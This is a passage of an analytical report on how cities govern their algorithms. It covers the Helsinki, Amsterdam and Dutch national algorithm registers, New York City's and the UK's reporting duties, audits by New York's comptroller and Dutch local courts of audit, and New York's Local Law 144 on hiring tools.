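Some of the text is also boilerplate. The City of Helsinki's *Helsinki chatbot*, which describes an outdoor recreation chatbot called Urho, repeats the passages on fairness, human oversight and risk in Talbotti's entry almost word for word. Both chatbots run on the same IBM product, so they may well share faults, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone examined them separately.

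### From two city lists to a national register

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers together in late September 2020. Wray (2020), in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, described them as probably the first of their kind. The cities worked with Saidot, a Finnish company that sells AI governance software (Amsterdam Smart City, *Amsterdam and Helsinki first cities in the world*). They also published a joint white paper to encourage other governments to follow. Amsterdam began with a handful of systems, including one for parking checks and one for sorting residents' reports of problems. A city official told VentureBeat that the list would grow to include all the city's algorithms. However, The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities* noted at the time that departments did not have to take part.

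Two years later each city had seven entries, according to *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency* (Wray, 2022). Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist at the city of Amsterdam, said that there were "a lot of hidden algorithms in the city", meaning decision-making rules that somebody had written into software. Finding and explaining them took far more work than building the website. Helsinki's chief digital officer said the list there was short because the city had few uses of AI, partly due to privacy law limiting the sensitive ones.

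Helsinki's register has barely grown since. The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* had nine entries in September 2026, eight for chatbots and one for a system that distributes library books among branches. It does not show when it was last updated. The entry for the chatbot Urho describes it as in use in one paragraph and as not in use in the next. The library system is listed as "still in the deployment phase", although the city introduced it in May 2019.

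The Dutch government launched a national algorithm register in December 2022 at parliament's request, drawing on Amsterdam's experience. On 1 January 2025, Amsterdam merged its own register into the national one, which cut the city's costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Residents and researchers can now compare Amsterdam's systems with those of other municipalities in one format. The city had 69 entries in the national register by June 2026.

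### How the Dutch register has grown

The earliest figures in the table come from Gemeente.nu (2024), a news site for Dutch municipalities, and the latest from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The December 2024 count comes from *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), by the transparency group Open State. Both 2025 counts come from a letter the interior ministry sent to parliament that September.

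| Date | Descriptions | Affiliated organisations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 109 | |
| February 2024 | 291 | |
| 2 December 2024 | 610 | |
| 1 January 2025 | 675 | |
| Early September 2025 | about 1,000 | 486 |
| April 2026 | 1,421 | 507 |
| 5 June 2026 | 1,450 | 513 |

The ministry wants 1,600 descriptions by the end of 2026. The number grew by about 50 a month in the second half of 2025 and about 22 a month in the first half of 2026. The slower rate would be just enough to reach the target.

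The number of affiliated organisations overstates participation, because an organisation can join without publishing anything. By June 2026, Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht had joined but had no entries. Of the 342 municipalities, 194 had published at least one description, up from 114 in December 2024. Together they had published 899 descriptions, a fifth of which came from Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam. Eleven of the twelve provinces had published 60 descriptions between them. Only two of the 25 regional public health services, which municipalities run jointly, had published any.

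The municipalities' share fell from 70% in December 2024 to 62%, although their number of entries doubled, because national bodies were catching up.

A register can grow without becoming more complete. If a city lists 20 algorithms one year and 40 the next, it may have found 20 that it was already using or bought 20 new ones. If it bought 60 in the meantime, it now has more unlisted algorithms than before. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the total number in use.

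### How much is missing

Open State and the consultancy The Green Land tried to estimate that total in December 2024. They looked at "impactful algorithms", the Dutch government's category for algorithms that noticeably affect people. The register counts high-risk AI systems separately. They used an average of ten per government organisation, an estimate from the developers of a Dutch human rights impact assessment. For the roughly 1,600 such organisations in the Netherlands, this gives 16,000 impactful algorithms and high-risk AI systems, including those still in development. The register listed 286 as impactful, or 1.8% of that total, which Open State rounded to 2%.

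The count of 286 excludes 25 entries for high-risk AI systems, although the total of 16,000 includes such systems. Adding them changes the share only slightly, to 1.9% (311 of 16,000).

The average of ten algorithms per organisation matters far more to the total, and it is an expert guess. Actual counts vary widely. The national tax administration counted 84 impactful algorithms, according to a finance ministry text on berthub.eu, while the Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, the prime minister's department, found one in an inventory completed in 2024. Many of the 1,600 organisations are small, so an average taken from large ones would inflate the total.

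The same experts put the number of algorithms at about 20 for a larger municipality and about five for a smaller one. If 40 of the 342 municipalities count as larger, the municipal total is about 2,300. Municipalities had 430 entries in the register in December 2024, and slightly more than half were impactful or high-risk. Counting only those, the register covered about a tenth of the municipal total, several times the share Open State estimated for government as a whole.

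Even so, Open State was very probably right that most impactful algorithms were missing from the register. The register would have been half complete only if all 1,600 organisations together used just 620 or so such algorithms, and the tax administration alone had 84. Open State also cited a 5% figure from the Netherlands Court of Audit, but it concerned AI systems in central government, so it does not confirm the estimate for cities.

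By June 2026 the register listed 653 impactful algorithms and 41 high-risk systems, which would be 4% of Open State's total. The other 757 entries, just over half of the register, were in neither category. An organisation can therefore help the government reach 1,600 entries by registering a minor algorithm.

Outsiders can find it difficult to make such a count themselves. In Washington, D.C., the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, found at least 29 automated decision systems, including ones for screening housing applicants and spotting possible fraud in food benefits. It could not make a complete list because many agencies withheld information that companies claimed as trade secrets, Wray reported in 2022.

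### Whether registration should be a legal duty

Dutch governments register their algorithms voluntarily, but the idea of making registration mandatory arose soon after the register began. In July 2023 the government told the Tweede Kamer (2023) about its work on a possible duty to register ahead of the AI Act, but ruled out introducing one quickly because legislation would take too long. Members of parliament asked about a duty again in January 2025.

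Eddie van Marum, the state secretary for digitalisation at the interior ministry, replied in September 2025 that a legal duty was not appropriate "at this moment (yet)" (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He argued that registrations were rising and that government bodies were handling algorithms more maturely. He preferred to turn the government's existing guidance on algorithms into standards that an independent IT auditor could check. A municipality's executive would then answer to its council for the auditor's findings, and the national regulators could build on that.

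Officials had given blunter reasons in June in an internal ministry memo, *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025). According to the memo, a duty to register algorithms would slow registration down, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive system of supervision. The memo does not explain how a duty would cause delay, but organisations might wait for the final rules before describing anything.

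Municipalities also had doubts about a duty to register algorithms. Andries Kok, a director at their national association, told Gemeente.nu in early 2024 that legislators should first be clear about what the duty was for and whether municipalities could meet it. He still expected one eventually, at least for high-risk algorithms.

The best argument for making registration mandatory is the voluntary system's record. In December 2023 all ministries promised that the register would be fully up to date in 2025. A year later they had published 22 algorithms between them, and five of the 15 ministries had published none. The finance ministry did not expect its benefits office to finish until 2026. That office was at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. In June 2026, 148 municipalities still had no entries, and their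 residents cannot tell whether their municipality uses no algorithms or has not described them.

The argument that a law would take too long has also weakened, since a bill introduced in 2023 might have been law by now. The need for costly supervision is a more serious objection, because a duty that nobody enforces would also leave gaps in the register. But voluntary registration needs supervision too if readers are to trust the entries. Van Marum acknowledged this when he asked the central government's audit service to test the entries' quality and completeness. Such a review can find poor entries, but it will not necessarily find algorithms that were never registered.

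The government has since relied on smaller steps. In the ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* of November 2025, Van Marum wrote that when an algorithm selects a case for an irregularities check that leads to a decision, the decision must mention the selection and preferably link to information such as a register entry. This would help residents more than a general list, because they would get the link when they have a reason to use it. Most organisations do not yet do this. Public service bodies questioned for a 2025 study said that their decisions did not mention such selection, according to the ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). The researchers added that organisations may not recognise all their tools as risk selection. An organisation is unlikely to register a tool as risk selection if it does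 not recognise it as such.

That policy response, from June 2026, still relied on organisations to fill the register. It promised parliament an update in October on possible changes to administrative law. Van Marum had also promised the upper house a decision by the end of 2026 on whether to make human rights impact assessments more binding for certain algorithms.

The AI Act will require registration in the EU database only for high-risk AI systems, which account for 41 of the Dutch register's entries. Registering the 653 impactful algorithms outside that category would remain voluntary.

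### Reporting duties in New York City and the United Kingdom

In 2017, New York City set up a task force on automated decisions, whose members later complained that they could not get information about the algorithms city agencies used. The city published a first summary of "high priority" tools in 2020, and Local Law 35 now requires a yearly report. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation recorded 31 tools at 11 agencies for 2022, 46 at 14 for 2023, 55 at 13 for 2024 and 86 at 19 for 2025.

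The UK government first published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, in 2021. In February 2024 it made the standard compulsory for central government departments, and it later extended the requirement to other national bodies that deal directly with the public. The requirement is government policy rather than a statute. Local councils may use the template but do not have to, so the standard does not require a council to disclose how it ranks housing applicants.

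| | Dutch national register | New York City, Local Law 35 | UK recording standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody | City agencies, every year | Central departments and some other national bodies; not councils |
| What counts | Any algorithm, in three categories | Tools that use AI or similar analysis, help make decisions and materially affect the public | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with it directly |
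| Who decides | The organisation | The agency, with guidance from the technology office | The organisation, with guidance from a central team |
| What can stay out | Anything; the ministry accepts secrecy where publication would help people evade checks | Tools that fail any of the three tests | Details that freedom of information law would protect, for example on national security |

In all three systems, the organisation that uses a tool decides whether it belongs on the list. This has worked unevenly in New York. The app icon that one department made with Gemini is listed, although it hardly affects anyone's rights or benefits. The police department reported three tools, and the finance department, the buildings department, the housing authority and 36 other bodies reported none.

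Agencies also choose how to label their tools. For 2025, the city added a field that rates each tool's autonomy on a four-level scale. The lowest level, "informative", means employees are free to use or disregard the output. The child welfare agency chose this level for the model that selects investigations for extra review. But the reviewers see only the cases the model ranked highest, not the scores, so they have no output to disregard.

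Alex Foard of the technology office told the city council in October 2024 that compliance had been 100% in all four years, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024). That can only mean that every agency sent a return, since the office cannot verify them all. Earlier reports gave both the number of tools "identified" and the number reported, so readers could see how many tools agencies had considered and left out. When council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked why the reports no longer gave the first number, Foard attributed the change to the switch from an executive order to Local Law 35.

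State auditors raised the issue of New York City's reliance on self-reporting in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city's spokesperson pointed to the record number of tools in the latest report. But that number could have risen because agencies used more AI, reported more of what they had, or read the definition more broadly. The comptroller's office, which reported for the first time, added two tools.

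One benefit of a duty to report is that agencies with nothing to list must say so. New York's agencies have to answer every year, so the finance department has stated publicly that it has no reportable tools, and a councillor or journalist who finds one can challenge that statement. A Dutch municipality with no entries has made no such statement. However, the British experience suggests that a duty without enforcement may achieve little at first. In January 2025, nearly a year after the standard became compulsory, the site held 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

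### Do registers show only the harmless systems?

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen made the best-known case against registers in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), a reply to an essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi praising Amsterdam and Helsinki. They called the registers "unbearably light" and warned of "ethics theatre", in which a city gains a reputation for openness by displaying a few uncontroversial systems while more sensitive ones stay out of view. They also objected that a register makes AI seem a normal part of administration, because it describes systems the city has already chosen and offers residents no way to refuse them.

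The first criticism fits Helsinki, whose entries are still almost all chatbots. It fits Amsterdam less well, because by the end of 2022 the city had listed systems for detecting the risk of poverty and for a programme to reduce serious crime. New York lists its model for predicting child abuse. Registers therefore include some sensitive systems, but readers cannot tell how many are missing. Auditors have found unregistered algorithms in Rotterdam. The Dutch government also accepts that organisations may withhold a fraud algorithm, or publish it without its risk indicators, so that applicants cannot adapt their behaviour to it. Organisations must be able to justify this, but registers may still be least informative for the people with most reason to want an explanation.

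The second criticism is harder to answer. A register only requires a city to describe its systems, while Somerville's ban on face surveillance limits what the city can do. A city could accurately describe a system that discriminates and keep using it.

Defenders reply that the main benefit comes before publication, because staff have to ask questions they might otherwise avoid. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, told Digital Government that being open about an algorithm pushes an organisation to stay critical of it. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI policy at the interior ministry, said that registration should start a discussion about whether a department did its impact assessment in time and whether some uses should end. Schmidt noted in 2022 that building Amsterdam's register helped convince colleagues that they should document their algorithms.

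This is plausible, but the register gives it little support. Of the 610 entries in December 2024, 127 recorded a data protection impact assessment and 15 a human rights impact assessment, according to Open State. Some of the other algorithms may not have needed an assessment, and the human rights assessment was fairly new and voluntary. Still, most entries were completed without recording either. The register also did not include the assessments themselves, so readers could not check how thorough they were.

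Amsterdam tested Smart Check thoroughly and then shelved it, but that decision cannot be credited to the register, because the city also had a separate framework for reviewing algorithms, developed in 2020. Kok, who favours registers, similarly said of Rotterdam's internal controls that a city sets its limits when it designs a system, and that publishing the algorithm afterwards does not set them.

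### Who uses them

Evidence that residents use registers is thin. Helsinki invites feedback on its entries, but the City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register* does not report how much the city has received or what changed as a result. In New York, a small number of residents improved the list through meetings that the city organised. In the summer of 2025 the technology office held four public sessions about its report in Queens libraries, with 10 to 30 people at each. It then asked agencies for more detail about data and vendors, and added questions on how often and how independently each tool works.

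Journalists and campaigners do use registers. Open State could criticise the Dutch ministries because the register let it count their entries. In November 2026 the New York journal Vital City based *AI and the City* (2026) on the Local Law 35 report and wrote that the city publishes "exactly which algorithms its agencies use". That claim is too strong, because nobody has fully verified the list. Readers of other registers may also mistake an official list for a complete one.

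Councils can also use registers. Kok said that an entry can start a council debate, and New York's council has questioned officials at length about the city's report. Those questions were useful, but most were about how agencies compile the list rather than about any particular tool.

The claim that registers help regulators rests mostly on assertion. Van Marum wrote that the Dutch register increasingly serves supervisors and researchers, and Kewal called it a starting point for regulators, but neither cited an investigation that had begun with an entry. Italy's data protection authority learned of the AI projects in Milan and Trento from the press. A complete register might have alerted it sooner, if the cities had recognised that they should declare those projects.

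## Audits: what reviewers found inside municipal governments

In 2024, Rotterdam's local court of audit identified more than 60 advanced algorithms in the city's administration, of which the city had registered about 20. Residents could not have learned of the others from the register, but auditors can find unregistered algorithms because the law lets them demand files and question staff. In New York City and several Dutch cities, auditors have found AI policies that departments did not fully apply, and follow-up audits found slow progress.

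### What auditors can demand

New York's elected state comptroller can audit city agencies as well as state ones. In the Netherlands, a local court of audit may examine any document held by the municipality that it needs for its work, and officials must answer its questions.

In the invented county, the register entry for the fraud score repeats the description in the vendor's brochure. An auditor with these powers could also ask for the contract, the record of the software update that introduced the score, and the files of everyone who scored above 70. By comparing those files with the investigators' conclusions, the auditor could find out how many flagged applicants had made honest claims and how long they waited for their money. The auditor could also interview the six caseworkers to learn whether any of them ever questions a score.

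Auditors also need standards to compare practice with, and New York City had few when the comptroller first looked at its use of AI. Agencies had to report some of their AI tools each year but had no rules or guidance on how to use them, according to Smart Cities Dive. The auditors could therefore check whether an agency kept track of its tools, but they had no city rule for judging whether it used them responsibly.

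Most auditors can recommend changes but not order them. They publish their findings with the government's reply, and some return a few years later to see what the government has done.

### Four New York City agencies in 2023

State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published the first audit in February 2023. It covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled the agencies responsible for child welfare, policing, schools and buildings. The auditors concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI and that each agency had developed its own methods, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023).

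The city had already tried to create central rules. In 2019, Mayor Bill de Blasio issued an executive order that created the post of algorithms management and policy officer and called for policies on the ethical use of algorithms. In the 25 months the order was in effect, the city set up a system for reporting tools but wrote no policies on using them fairly and created no way to handle complaints. De Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, abolished the post in 2022.

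None of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking what its AI tools were meant to do or what they achieved. Only the child welfare agency kept detailed records, and it could show that it had taken steps against bias in its tools, which include a model that selects investigations for extra review. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation reports that the agency has since retrained that model on newer cases, partly because changes in policy and practice had made the old data a poorer guide. An agency without good records could easily miss such a change.

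The police department told the auditors that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests face recognition software, had evaluated its tool. But the auditors found no evidence that the department had reviewed the evaluation or decided what level of accuracy it would accept. The department therefore had no basis for deciding when errors were too frequent, although a false match could lead officers to the wrong person. The finding does not show that the software was inaccurate. The department has long said that it uses face recognition to assist human investigators.

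The buildings department said it used no AI itself, but it let the inspectors it approves to check building facades use AI. It told the auditors that it did not think overseeing this was its responsibility, so it had no record of which tools inspectors used. If a tool missed a dangerous crack, the department would have relied on the inspector's report without knowing that AI had contributed to it. The department still reported no tools of its own for 2025, which could be accurate even if every inspector used AI.

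The auditors also found gaps in the city's public list. The education department had not reported Teach to One 360, a tool that uses AI to create personalised lesson plans. Agencies reported 23 tools to the city in 2020, and the city published 16 of them. Some of the missing tools came from the probation department, and the city said they did not need to be disclosed. Probation reported no tools for 2025. The list does not show whether the department stopped using the earlier ones or still considers them exempt.

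City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration, and that merging the city's technology bodies had made a more centralised approach possible. The first point was fair, since de Blasio was mayor for three of the nearly four years audited. But the new administration had abolished the one post created to oversee algorithms.

### What had changed by 2026

In 2023, DiNapoli's office recommended that the city adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in its AI policies, and introduce policies to create an effective governance structure. Its follow-up, published on 27 August 2026, reported that the technology office had partially implemented all three recommendations as of April.

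| Subject | First audit, 2019–2022 | Follow-up, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | No citywide rules on responsible use | Preliminary guidance on generative AI; no consistent citywide standards |
| Approval and risk | Each agency used its own methods | Risk assessment process still in development; requirements for approving tools unfinished |
| Accuracy and bias | No formal policies for tracking outcomes at the four agencies | Procedures for data quality and for monitoring accuracy and bias unfinished |
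| Inventory | Some tools missing from the public list | Still incomplete |
| Complaints | No mechanism | No formal process |
| Coordination | Policy officer's post abolished | Citywide steering committee |

The city had also developed definitions of AI, but the auditors found that there was still no consensus on what the term covers. Agencies that disagree about the definition will report different tools.

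Much of the new system depends on agencies' cooperation. The technology office was conducting risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis", and agencies still reported their own tools, according to Route Fifty. Alex Foard of the technology office told a council hearing in early 2026 that his office could not force agencies to report a tool or change one, according to StateScoop's *NYC oversight hearing exposes gaps in agencies' use of AI, surveillance tools*. An agency could therefore go without an assessment, or accept one and ignore the advice. Voluntary reviews do have some advantages, as staff may be more open with an adviser than with an inspector.

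The city replied that it was reviewing the report and its recommendations. It also pointed to the growth of its public list, which does not answer the criticism of self-reporting.

The city's own progress figures are much more favourable than the audit. In November 2025, the technology office said it had "addressed" 35 of the 37 goals in its 2023 AI Action Plan, but City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) noted that it was unclear which goals the city had completed. The plan also called for the city to develop the risk assessment process, which would identify dangerous systems before agencies use them. Smart Cities Dive reported that the follow-up audit found this process still in development in April 2026.

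The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation has also replaced its preliminary guidance with a fuller version, *New York City Generative AI Use Guidance*, which describes the problems generative AI can raise and recommends ways to deal with them. This gives auditors a clearer standard to compare practice with, although its recommendations are weaker than rules.

### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

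By then the city council had ordered a stronger system. On 25 November 2025 it voted 48 to 0 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would assess the risks of algorithmic tools before agencies use them, take complaints from the public and carry out "corrective action", according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The office must also run a public platform for questions and comments about particular tools.

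The vote led to three laws, listed as Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 in intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* (2025). The first creates the office, the second requires it to set basic standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public, and the third requires it to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before use. The New York City Council (2025) called the package one of the first comprehensive municipal frameworks in the United States.

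The office was due to exist by June 2026. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it, although the city's budget included $1.4 million for six new employees. That summer, City Hall said the office was moving ahead. By early September, the city had announced nothing further about the office's work.

The technology office had opposed an earlier version of the bill. In October 2024, Foard told the council that the new office might disrupt the risk assessment process his office was developing and its arrangements for the yearly list of tools. He also said the new office would take over some duties of the city's Commission on Human Rights, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024). The concern about overlap was reasonable, because the commission already investigates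 discrimination. The argument about risk assessments looks weaker now, because that process was still unfinished in April 2026.

On paper, the laws address most of the gaps the auditors found. They would replace voluntary reviews with assessments before use, apply the standards across the city, and give residents somewhere to complain. Corrective action is the most important addition, because the technology office says it can only advise. Under the first version of the bill, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, the office would have analysed tools that agencies provided and made recommendations, but corrective action was not among its duties.

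The inventory could remain incomplete, however, because it lists the systems the office has assessed, and agencies may use many more. The council will also receive summaries of the assessments, so it may have to ask for the full documents to learn how the office tested a tool.

Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York advocacy group, told the council in October 2025 that the bills did not specify the standards for using AI or the criteria for audits. Leaving these to the office lets it update them as the technology changes, but the office must write the standards before anyone can judge whether agencies meet them.

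The office's independence is also uncertain. City & State describes it as independent, but under the bill's first version the technology commissioner would have set it up and the mayor would have appointed its director. A director appointed by the mayor may get agencies to cooperate faster than an outsider could, but may also be reluctant to publish a finding that embarrasses the mayor. Outside audits would still be needed, because the state comptroller does not depend on the mayor for the job.

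Six employees could probably assess some new tools, but not every tool. Agencies reported 31 more tools for 2025 than for 2024, or about five for each future employee. They would also have to write standards, answer complaints and look at tools already in use. John Paul Farmer, a former city chief technology officer, asked whether reviews would be fast enough for agencies and flexible enough to let them test low-risk tools. The office could deal with both problems by examining a child welfare model closely and spending very little time on an app for making icons.

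### Dutch local courts of audit

Since 2023, every Dutch municipality has been required to have its own local court of audit or share one. These courts have an advantage over the national register because they can examine how officials work as well as what they have written down.

Rotterdam's court of audit first studied the city's algorithms in 2021. It found that the city paid some attention to ethics but that awareness was not widespread among officials. It warned that this could lead to opaque systems and biased results, citing the city's model for selecting welfare recipients for investigation.

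The 2024 follow-up provides a count of Rotterdam's algorithms to compare with the number registered, which the national register cannot provide. By that count, the city had registered at most about a third of its advanced algorithms. Registration was voluntary, so Rotterdam had not necessarily broken a rule, and some of the unregistered algorithms may have had little effect on residents. Still, the count is well above the 20 or so impactful algorithms that experts had estimated for a larger municipality. Although the two categories differ, the gap suggests that estimates of the total could be far too low for the biggest cities.

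Utrecht's court of audit reported in December 2025 that the city did not consistently follow its own guidelines on algorithms. Utrecht publishes entries in the national register, so a city can be relatively open about which algorithms it has while its departments apply safeguards unevenly. Each entry describes a single algorithm, so the register is unlikely to reveal this pattern.

### Weaknesses that recur

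Utrecht had guidelines, but officials did not always follow them, so more guidance would do little unless somebody checked whether departments used it. New York City had an action plan, a steering committee and guidance, but had not finished the procedures setting out when an agency must reject a tool. Even a binding rule can have little effect if it is poorly enforced. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the comptroller's office called the city's enforcement of its law on hiring software "ineffective".

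Optional assessments are a related weakness. Departments have reasons to skip them, because an assessment takes time and may show that a project should be delayed or abandoned. New York City left the choice to its agencies, and the Dutch human rights assessment is also voluntary.

Agencies can also fail to act on a risk after someone has identified it. The police department could cite an outside evaluation of its face recognition tool but could not show that anyone there had read it. The buildings department knew that inspectors might use AI but considered it someone else's concern. Neither department had taken the simple step of naming an official who must read the evidence and decide whether to continue.

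Councils are then left with general information. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the New York council's technology committee, said at the 2026 hearing that two earlier requests for information about agencies' use of AI and biometric data had gone unanswered. Foard named three tools that use biometric data, which identifies people by features such as their faces, but his office had no comprehensive list of the agencies that collect it. He said his office had no information about biometric data collected for purposes other than algorithmic decisions, and that another city law covers such collection. The city's new chief technology officer had started work that day, which De La Rosa accepted as a partial excuse. Even so, councillors had to question officials at a public hearing to get facts that an auditor could have demanded in writing.

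State agencies have these problems too. In 2025 DiNapoli's office audited four New York State agencies and called central guidance and oversight of their AI "inadequate", according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The state then asked agencies to report their own AI use. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public. In New York City, 19 of 58 agencies reported at least one tool for 2025. The definitions differ, so the city is not necessarily more open than the state, but both rely on agencies to judge their own tools. The state has not solved this problem for its own agencies, so it is not well placed to help its cities.

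### Do audits change behaviour?

New York City did more to govern AI after the 2023 audit than before it. The action plan, the generative AI guidance, the steering committee and the law creating the new office all followed. But the audit may not have caused these changes. In January 2023, a month before the audit appeared, the city was already hiring a director of AI whose duties included an AI strategy. ChatGPT had also been released in November 2022, the last month that the audit covered, and many governments wrote guidance on generative AI soon afterwards. The council, too, had been dissatisfied with the city's oversight of algorithms for years.

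The city was slow to act on the comptroller's recommendations. Three years after the auditors recommended a governance framework, agencies could still avoid a risk assessment and residents still had no formal way to complain. The audit may have contributed to other changes, but it did not lead the city to complete these steps.

Rotterdam stopped using the welfare model in 2021, the same year the court of audit criticised it. Three years later, most of the city's advanced algorithms were still missing from the register. This may be because criticism of a particular system gives an official a specific decision to make, while a recommendation to improve governance requires many departments to change their routines. Two cities are too few to establish this, and Rotterdam may have had other reasons for dropping the model. But the explanation is worth testing, because auditors can choose whether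 to examine one system closely or a whole city in outline.

A follow-up can also miss important changes. DiNapoli's three recommendations concerned citywide policy, so their status does not show whether the police department has since set an accuracy threshold or the buildings department has asked inspectors about AI. Auditors would learn more by asking the same agencies the same questions again and checking some of the tools directly.

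Audits are also slow. The first New York audit ended just as generative AI was becoming popular, and the follow-up came more than three years later. For 2025, at least one city agency and four mayoral offices reported using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and suggesting interview questions. An auditor who visits every three years could miss a tool that an agency adopted and dropped between visits, unless the agency kept records.

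### Which governments get audited

Auditors have limited budgets and tend to choose large governments or troubled projects. For example, New York City's comptroller audited MyCity, an online services system on which the city had spent $100 million, and found it poorly managed (*Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's* MyCity system). Spending their budgets this way is sensible because a failure in such places can affect many people, but it leaves most local governments unexamined.

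The Dutch audits are also biased toward large municipalities. Courts of audit have examined algorithms in Amsterdam, Rotterdam, Utrecht, Enschede and Deventer, five of the country's 342 municipalities. Deventer, the smallest of the five, has roughly 100,000 residents, about twice the average for a Dutch municipality. In November 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom published a study of the legal basis for algorithms and the use of impact assessments in the ten largest municipalities, but only about a fifth of the population lives there. As a campaign group, Bits of Freedom also lacks an auditor's right to demand internal files.

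Oversight in small municipalities could be better or worse than in these cities. Small municipalities probably run fewer algorithms and build fewer themselves, which leaves less to oversee. But they have fewer specialists and depend more on vendors, so they may not notice when a software update adds a score. A small municipality's court of audit may have money for only one or two studies a year, and a study of AI competes with subjects such as youth care and housing.

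Auditors could reach more of these places without a full investigation. New York's comptroller already audits the finances and computer security of towns and villages, and during those visits could also ask which software scores or ranks residents, who checks the results, and whether the contract allows tests. The answers would not show whether a tool was fair, but they would at least identify places where nobody could tell whether it was.

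## Compliance studies: New York City's hiring audit law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law allows employers to screen job applicants with certain software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law makes the city a regulator of other organisations' AI. Two research teams and the state comptroller have examined the results and found few published audits and very little enforcement, but nobody has been able to work out how many employers are breaking the law.

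### What an employer must do

The city council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then wrote the detailed rules and delayed the law's start twice. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) "in the city". For an employer, "in the city" means that the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is fully remote but attached to one. Only city residents have a right to notice, so an employer does not have to tell a New Jersey resident who applies for a job in Manhattan that it uses an AEDT.

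Software must meet three conditions to count as an automated employment decision tool. First, it must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, which the rules limit to techniques where a computer at least partly determines the inputs and their relative importance. Second, it must help with an employment decision, which includes screening at any stage. Searching a résumé bank for people to invite to apply does not count, because they have not yet applied. Third, it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules, a tool's score does this only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgment.

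The third condition depends on how the employer uses the software. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé-scoring tool. One gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between experience and a writing sample. The other weighs all three equally. Only the first company needs an audit, although a low score could lead either company to reject an applicant.

A company whose tool meets all three conditions needs a new bias audit every year. The auditor cannot be someone who helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. DCWP does not approve auditors. The main result is an impact ratio for each group. If the tool selects people, the ratio is based on the share of the group that advances. If it only scores them, the ratio is based on the share that scores above the median. The audit compares the sexes, seven racial or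 ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so a full audit has 23 ratios. It does not have to cover age or disability.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit and the date it starts using the tool on the jobs section of its website. It must also tell applicants at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

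The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. They add that the law does not specify whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting.

### Whether the law covers city agencies

The law probably covers city agencies too. It applies to any "employer", and neither the law nor DCWP's rules define that word or exempt public bodies. Wright and colleagues read the law as covering both private employers and city agencies. *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, classifies the law as applying "primarily" to the private sector, which is compatible with that reading because most of the city's employers are private.

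The city's own lawyers bring cases under the law, so enforcing it against a city agency would require them to act against another part of the city government. That makes a fine unlikely, but the agency still has a duty to get an audit.

The council has at least recognised that agencies might use such tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how AEDTs affect city employees, including how the city hires them, and uses Local Law 144's definition of an AEDT. The study does not replace the yearly audit.

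Agencies may need few audits. A civil service exam with a fixed answer key is not an automated employment decision tool, because no computer decides how much each question counts. A chatbot that suggests interview questions is not one either, because it does not score anyone. But a department that ranked applicants mainly by a machine-learning score would need an audit, as a bank would.

### The impact ratio and missing data

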